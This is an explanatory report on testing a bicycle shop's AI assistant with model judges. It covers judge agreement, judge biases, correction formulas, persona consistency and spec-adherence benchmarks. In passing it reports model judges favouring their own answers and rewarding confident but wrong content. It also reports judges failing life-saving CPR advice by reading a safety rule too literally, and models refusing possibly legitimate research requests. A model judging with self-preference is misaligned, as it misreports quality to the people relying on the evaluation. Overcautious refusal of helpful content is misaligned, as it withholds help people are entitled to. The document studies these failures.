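*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with existing labels on three benchmarks. On one of these, MT-Bench, experts had chosen the better of two answers or called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa there, at 0.51, although it agreed with people 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but by their own formula, 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage excludes ties, but kappa seems to include them, so the judges' trouble with ties probably explains much of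 the gap. Ties matter for tone because two different replies can both sound right.

Fifteen of the 21 judges had a higher kappa on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, than on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached 0.88 on JudgeBench and 0.49 on MT-Bench. The other six, all older or smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, had a lower kappa on JudgeBench. Ji and colleagues found a weakness more relevant to the shop. Their judge agreed with three human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another, but agreement was low on tone and on consistency of style. They decided not to base any numerical claims on those two measures.

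### Biases in model judges

| Bias | What researchers found | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured one position | Show each pair in both orders |
| Formatting | Four of five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content | Remove formatting before marking |
| Length | Results conflict | Count sentences with software |
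| Self-preference | Judges tend to favour their own answers | Use another company's model and hide who wrote what |
| Confidence | Judges reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong | Mark facts and tone separately |

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how formatting affects the choices of model judges from 2024 and 2025. On 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. A configuration whose samples are plain sentences could therefore score worse than the unconfigured model just because its responses contain less Markdown.

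Soumik found almost no position bias, even in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where Norman and colleagues found a good deal. Their methods may explain the difference. Soumik tested pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict, while Norman and colleagues used answers that differed. Method may also explain their disagreement about length. Norman and colleagues saw almost no link between length and verdict across ordinary pairs. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, and found that Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models tended to favour the padded answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one.

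*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) considers self-preference especially worrying because it can directly undermine the evaluation. Its title also gives a reason to hide the labels. The warning about confident answers comes from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which also notes that judges are better at comparing two answers than at rating one alone. The shop could therefore ask a judge which of two replies sounds more like the owner's emails, and use software to check the yes-or-no rules where it can.

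Soumik's most effective remedy combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair of responses in both orders. It counted a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the best result was still 71% agreement, a kappa of 0.55.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If the owner marks some of the replies, the shop can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust its totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

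true pass rate = (judged pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of bad replies that it fails. In the paper's example, these are 0.9 and 0.7. Two versions with true pass rates of 80% and 70% would then appear to score 78% and 72%, so a ten-point difference would look like six points. The formula recovers the true rates. For the first version, (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.8.

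The correction widens the interval, partly because q₀ and q₁ are estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, with the same error rates, getting the interval under 10 points wide took about 200 human-marked answers, even with unlimited answers from the judge.

The judge's error rates may also differ between versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that assuming equal error rates can produce a false winner when two versions are nearly tied. Suppose 75% of replies are truly good with or without samples, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones. If it passes 30% of bad replies from the instructions-only version but 50% of those from the version with samples, because they borrow the owner's phrases, the version with samples will appear to lead 80% to 75%. The owner therefore needs to mark replies from every version.

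### Measuring whether a persona holds

A single mark for a whole reply can hide a lapse within it. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) had 12 models write essays, social media posts and interview answers in 15 personalities, and used GPT-4o to score each sentence from 1 to 5. On this scale, their measure of consistency within an answer is

consistency = 1 − (standard deviation of the sentence scores) / 2

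A persona who is neither introverted nor extroverted has a score of 3. Four sentences that each score 3 have a consistency of 1. Four that score 1, 5, 1 and 5 also average 3, but their consistency is 0 because they alternate between the extremes. Similarly, a shop reply that is effusive in one sentence and curt in the next might average out as "friendly".

Scoring individual sentences added less elsewhere. The share of sentences that fitted the persona correlated at 0.91 with the ordinary whole-answer measure, so the two mostly agreed. A good reply may need to change its tone, for example from an apology to a plain price, and sentence scoring would count that change against it. The models Shin and colleagues tested are now old.

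*PICon* (2026) instead questions persona agents over many turns to see whether their claims stay consistent. None of the eight widely used agents it tested did well on all three of its dimensions. It could catch an assistant that gives two different dates for the shop's opening, but not one that slips back into the default assistant style, because it doesn't test style.

### Testing models against published behaviour documents

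Companies have the same problem as the shop, but with much longer documents. OpenAI's suite has 596 test conversations for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

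The model with the highest score was also the judge, so self-preference may have raised its score. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because these don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The requests are also simple and everyday, without tricks. OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a minimum requirement, that a company's model should meet the company's own rules when the same model judges its responses. By this measure, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. These scores aren't a fair ranking because each company had a different document, and Google's was a 2022 set of rules for an assistant called Sparrow.

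Some low scores came from judges reading a rule too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger asked for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. The bicycle shop's three-sentence limit has the same weakness. A judge might fail a reply for adding a fourth sentence, "Please stop riding it", even though the owner would want that sentence.

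In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find such weaknesses. They had models write requests that set two values against each other, such as doing the task as asked and serving the business well. They also wrote variants in which the user clearly favoured one side, then collected answers from 12 models to more than 300,000 requests.

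Five of these models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same Spec. All five broke it in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Some of these cases exposed a contradiction in the Spec. For example, refusing a request that might be for legitimate research broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it broke a safety rule. Other cases may just be hard. The three models that judged compliance often interpreted the Spec differently, and their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was only 0.42.

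The shop can easily borrow this method by giving its file to several models and sending each the same awkward requests. If one model offers a free chain to the customer who forced the gear and another quotes a price, the file probably doesn't make clear who pays, and the owner should add a rule or a sample. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence that models follow their specifications, and raises the question of whether businesses that build on those models should also publish specifications and evidence.

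### Repeating the test when the model changes

A passing result applies to one version of one model. Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, which can change both the assistant and the judge. The shop should therefore keep its requests, its standard and a batch of old replies marked by the owner, and rerun the test both on a schedule and after every announced upgrade.

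The judge should first mark the old replies again. If its verdicts on them have changed, its new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. If they haven't, a change in the results more likely comes from the assistant. The owner should also rerun the version with no steering, because a new model may be briefer or warmer by default. If that version now meets the standard, the owner can delete the three complaints, which also removes any needless apologies they cause.
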